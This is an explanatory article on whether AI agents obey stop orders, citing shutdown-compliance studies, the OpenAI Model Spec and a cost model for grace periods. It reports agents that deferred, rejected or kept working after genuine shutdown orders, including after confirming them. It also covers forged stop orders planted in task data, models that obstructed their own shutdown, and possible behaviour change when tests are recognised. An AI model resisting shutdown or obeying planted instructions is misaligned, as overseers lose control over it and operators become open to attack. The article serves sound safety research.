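Each test starts with a recording of an agent at work, including its instructions, its replies and the results of its commands. The researchers cut the recording off partway, insert a stop order and give the edited recording to a model, which must respond as if it had been doing the work.

The recordings came from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software for agents to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs that agents do by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers drew 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and tried six stop orders at ten points in each task or session.

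All six orders were to stop immediately. One was just an instruction to stop now. In the others, the stated reason was an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or the agent's having used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it is allowed to read and write).

The model could stop, ask to defer the shutdown, reject it, or first check who sent the order. The check relied on a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key, and a program outside the model's control checked the signature on request.

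Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model deferred or rejected the shutdown, or tried to continue the task. The test blocked further task commands, so attempts to continue had no effect.

| Model (developer) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
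| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low, but they exclude empty or malformed replies, which neither stopped nor continued the work. On Terminal-Bench, the models registered a stop in only 90.3% of responses, so for an operator who needs a clear stop, the failure rate there is nearly 10% rather than 3.6%.

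The averages also combine orders with very different results. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-incident orders but 2% of the task cancellations. On SWE-chat, its highest failure rate was 18%, for the plain order to stop.

Results for one model are weak evidence about another from the same company. In a smaller trial without signatures, the researchers gave 19 models the plain order once on each of the 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of the tasks, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 always stopped. An operator who switches an agent to a different model would have to retest whether it stops.

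### Removing the signature check

The researchers also ran the six orders on the two benchmarks with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. They report that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. These figures exaggerate the change, because only the runs without signatures counted a reply with no decision as non-compliant. The share of responses in which the model registered a stop is a fairer comparison. The last column of this table covers forged orders.

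| Terminal-Bench 2 | Stopped, signature available | Stopped, no signature | Stopped on a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

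Six of the seven models stopped less often without the signature, and the stop rates for Kimi, Qwen and Fable 5 fell by 17 to 23 percentage points. DeepSeek stopped more often without it. When the signature was available, a fifth of DeepSeek's replies contained no decision, possibly because the response format was more complicated.

Some of the failures to follow unsigned orders may have been reasonable caution, because the order appeared where the model expected the output of its last command, and an attacker could also put text there.

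### Forged stop orders

Perez observes that people can fail to use a stop when they should, or can use it without cause. For an agent, the second failure includes obeying a stop order from someone with no right to give one.

To test this, Biyani and colleagues hid a forged emergency order from the overseer in data that the agent had to read for its task, such as spreadsheets, program code and database results. The right response was to keep working, but the seven models stopped in 64 of 224 trials. Gemini, which almost always obeyed genuine orders, also obeyed 26 of the 32 forged ones. Qwen, the model least likely to obey genuine orders when they were unsigned, obeyed no forged ones. Fable 5 obeyed one forged order, but it also ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the genuine orders when they were unsigned.

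A forged stop command could do real damage. For example, anyone who could add a line to a supplier's invoice might be able to halt the agent that tops up a company's payment account, and payments would start to fail a few hours later.

Signatures should help agents reject forged orders, but the study did not test this. Its forged orders came only in the runs without signatures, and every completed check on the benchmarks confirmed that the order was genuine. A signature protects an agent only if the agent checks it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in nearly all of its responses but completed a check in only 7% of them. If it had treated a forgery the same way, the signature would have made almost no difference.

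### Why some models kept working

A separate model read each non-compliant response and assigned it one reason, based on what the agent had written. The reason an agent states may not be what caused its behaviour.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The order seemed suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task came first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
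| The work was nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The agent accepted the order but chose to defer | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| The order was a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Doubts about the sender do not explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

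On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, partly because more responses claimed the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer responses put the task first or described it as nearly finished. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth to 2.9% in the last, largely because fewer of its responses expressed suspicion of the orders.

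The responses to the budget warning are the most relevant to grace periods. An agent that has used 95% of its budget can still do a little work, as can an agent with a few seconds of grace period left. The warning told the agent to stop anyway, but in one case Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without signatures, the budget warning had the highest failure rate of the six orders on both benchmarks, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop for 70% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4% of the overseer's orders.

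An operator who announces a 30-second grace period might therefore prompt some agents to work faster. It would probably be safer to order the agent to stop its task and give it a short list of steps it may still take, without mentioning how much time remains. The study did not compare such wordings.

### What the tests leave open

None of the 63,000 tests included a grace period, so the rates could overstate or understate how often an agent would misuse one. Kimi's plan to submit a finished fix counted against it because the order said to stop immediately, but submitting finished work might be a sensible use of a five-second grace period. A model that stopped at once, however, counted as a success even if it left something half done, as an agent in the record-moving example would if it stopped after copying the 600th record but before deleting the original.

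Deferrals give a rough idea of how often agents ask for more time. They made up fewer than 1% of responses in each of the three collections, as calculated from the published breakdown. About a third of the deferrals on SWE-chat came from models that accepted the order and mentioned no unfinished work, so they may have picked the wrong command. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models asked for nothing and kept issuing task commands, so an operator who watched only for refusals and requests for delay would have missed them.

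The tests have other limits. All the tasks involved software, and the models were pursuing goals that someone had given them, not goals they might have picked up in training. The models also had no chance to prevent the stop order from being sent, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a stop would have had a perfect score. In other controlled experiments, some models have obstructed their own shutdown.

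A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a set of transcripts from real use, while the two benchmarks scored 0.95 or more. The SWE-chat tests therefore looked fairly realistic to the judges, but the tested models may still have recognised them as tests.

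### Halting an agent in the middle of a live task

In a smaller study, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, the agents' commands were actually executed. Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's health and write a summary, which usually took about four commands. After the first or second command, the agent received an order to issue no more commands and report what it had done.

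Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the order to stop, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. In half the trials the order came at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half it came as a message in the conversation, and the agents always acknowledged it, but only after finishing the work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order came in a command's output.

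Munirathinam then tried six models on a simulated task. They stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. The agents took 195 actions after the stop order, an average of 1.6 per trial.

These agents understood the order and used the grace period to finish the job, as critics of grace periods fear. But the job was short and harmless, and most of the models were older than those in the larger study. An agent might behave differently if finishing meant moving 400 more records.

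The order comes from a standard that Munirathinam proposes for orders sent by servers to agents. Under the standard, an agent must not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue, but should complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state", which is a fair description of how an agent should use a grace period. The order the agents received told them to stop now and did not mention this step, so the experiment tested only the rule against continuing because work is unfinished.

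Munirathinam also tested a program in the harness that watched for the stop order and ended the agent's loop as soon as it appeared. This worked in all 120 trials, as expected, because the model had no part in the decision. But a stop that doesn't depend on the model still needs a way to check who ordered it. The program looked for a fixed phrase in the output of the agent's tools, so anyone who could plant that phrase in a file could presumably stop the agent every time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored a few of the forged orders.

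*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes something closer to a real grace period. A coding assistant ran by itself for tens of hours, and a controlling program reset its session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the program sent it an instruction to update its memory files, which is an example of a warning that gives an agent one specific task to do before it is stopped. Because the assistant started again with those files, the setup didn't test whether an agent would accept being stopped for good.

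A direct test could combine the two studies' methods. It would interrupt agents at many points in a task, give them a fixed time and a short list of permitted steps for winding down, and let their commands run on copies of real systems. The researchers would then count the actions that were not on the list and inspect what each agent left behind.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers can also tell a model in advance how to respond to a stop order. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the *Model Spec* (October 2025), which ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

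A user who gives an agent a task and later tells it to stop has therefore cancelled the task. The agent should not weigh the unfinished work against the stop order, because the instruction to do that work no longer applies. A user's stop order could be weaker if the developer assigned the task, because the developer's instructions rank higher.

The same document gives no authority to text in tool outputs or quoted data unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. An agent that follows this rule would ignore a stop order planted in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed 12 of the 32 planted orders, so it did not follow the rule reliably. OpenAI had acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

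OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes models that use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adds guidance on oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. The change may be modest in practice, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practical effect.

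A principle of cooperation would not by itself determine how an agent should use a grace period. Someone would still have to define winding down, as they would for an agent that ranks stopping above everything else.

### Comparing the expected costs

The earlier calculation for the record-moving agent assumed that a successful halt did no harm while it was under way. That is often untrue. A robot takes time to come to rest, and an agent may leak data until it closes a connection. A fuller comparison uses these quantities:

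- *L*₀ is the cost of the disorder after an immediate cut.
- *L*₁ is the cost of the disorder that remains after a successful controlled stop.
- *h* is the harm done each second until the agent stops.
- *t* is the time a successful stop takes, in seconds.
- *T* is the length of the grace period, in seconds.
- *q* is the chance that the controlled stop fails, so that the agent keeps acting until the cut.

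An immediate cut costs *L*₀. A controlled stop has an expected cost of

(1 − *q*)(*ht* + *L*₁) + *q*(*hT* + *L*₀).

As in the earlier calculation, a failed stop ends in the same disorder as an immediate cut.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L*₀ is 10 and *L*₁ is 0.5, in any unit of loss, and that a successful stop takes 20 seconds of a 60-second grace period.

| Situation | Harm per second (*h*) | Chance of failure (*q*) | Immediate cut | Controlled stop |
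|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine stop | 0.01 | 2% | 10 | About 0.9 |
| Emergency | 1 | 50% | 10 | About 45 |

In the routine case, the controlled stop has an expected loss of 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.5) + 0.02 × (0.6 + 10), or about 0.9. In the emergency, its expected loss is 0.5 × (20 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (60 + 10), or about 45.

In the emergency, an immediate cut is better even if the agent is perfectly reliable. If *q* were zero, the loss from a controlled stop would still be 20.5, because 20 seconds of harm outweighs the benefit of a tidier finish. With these numbers, an immediate cut is always better once the harm exceeds 0.475 per second, which is (*L*₀ − *L*₁)/*t*. Whether the agent can be trusted to stop affects the choice only below that rate.

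Suppose the harm is 0.3 per second. The next table uses three models' rates of failing to register a stop on Terminal-Bench, with signatures available, as stand-ins for *q*. The match is imperfect because those models had been ordered to stop at once.

| Model | Borrowed value of *q* | Cost with a 60-second grace period | Cost with a 25-second grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
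| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 12.1 | 9.4 |

The loss from an immediate cut is still 10, so with a 60-second grace period the controlled stop is better than a cut for the first two models but not for Qwen. Shortening the grace period to 25 seconds, just over the time a successful stop needs, makes the controlled stop slightly better for Qwen too.

Some of these quantities are fairly easy to find. The operator sets *T* and can measure *t* in drills. Tests on copies of the real systems can give estimates of *L*₀ and *L*₁, although they will miss any unrecorded work the agent has started.

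*L*₀ can also be too low if the cut takes effect later than it appears to. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in current agent frameworks, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. An operator who overlooks such effects will underestimate the loss from an immediate cut and so underrate the controlled stop, which ends in an immediate cut only when it fails.

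The quantities *h* and *q* are the hardest to estimate. Harm from a software agent seldom arrives at a steady rate. An agent might do nothing wrong for 59 seconds and then send a €1 million payment. An average doesn't show that risk, and limiting payment size would reduce it more than shortening the grace period would.

The failure rate *q* varies with the model, the task, the wording of the order and the reason for the stop, and drills mostly measure it for healthy agents. A hijacked agent is more likely to ignore the order and likely to do more harm each second, so *q* and *h* tend to rise together. In the illustration, if 95 stops in 100 were routine and 5 were emergencies, using the controlled stop every time would give an average loss of about 3.1. Using an immediate cut for only the emergencies would reduce that to about 1.4, provided that the operator could tell which stops were emergencies.
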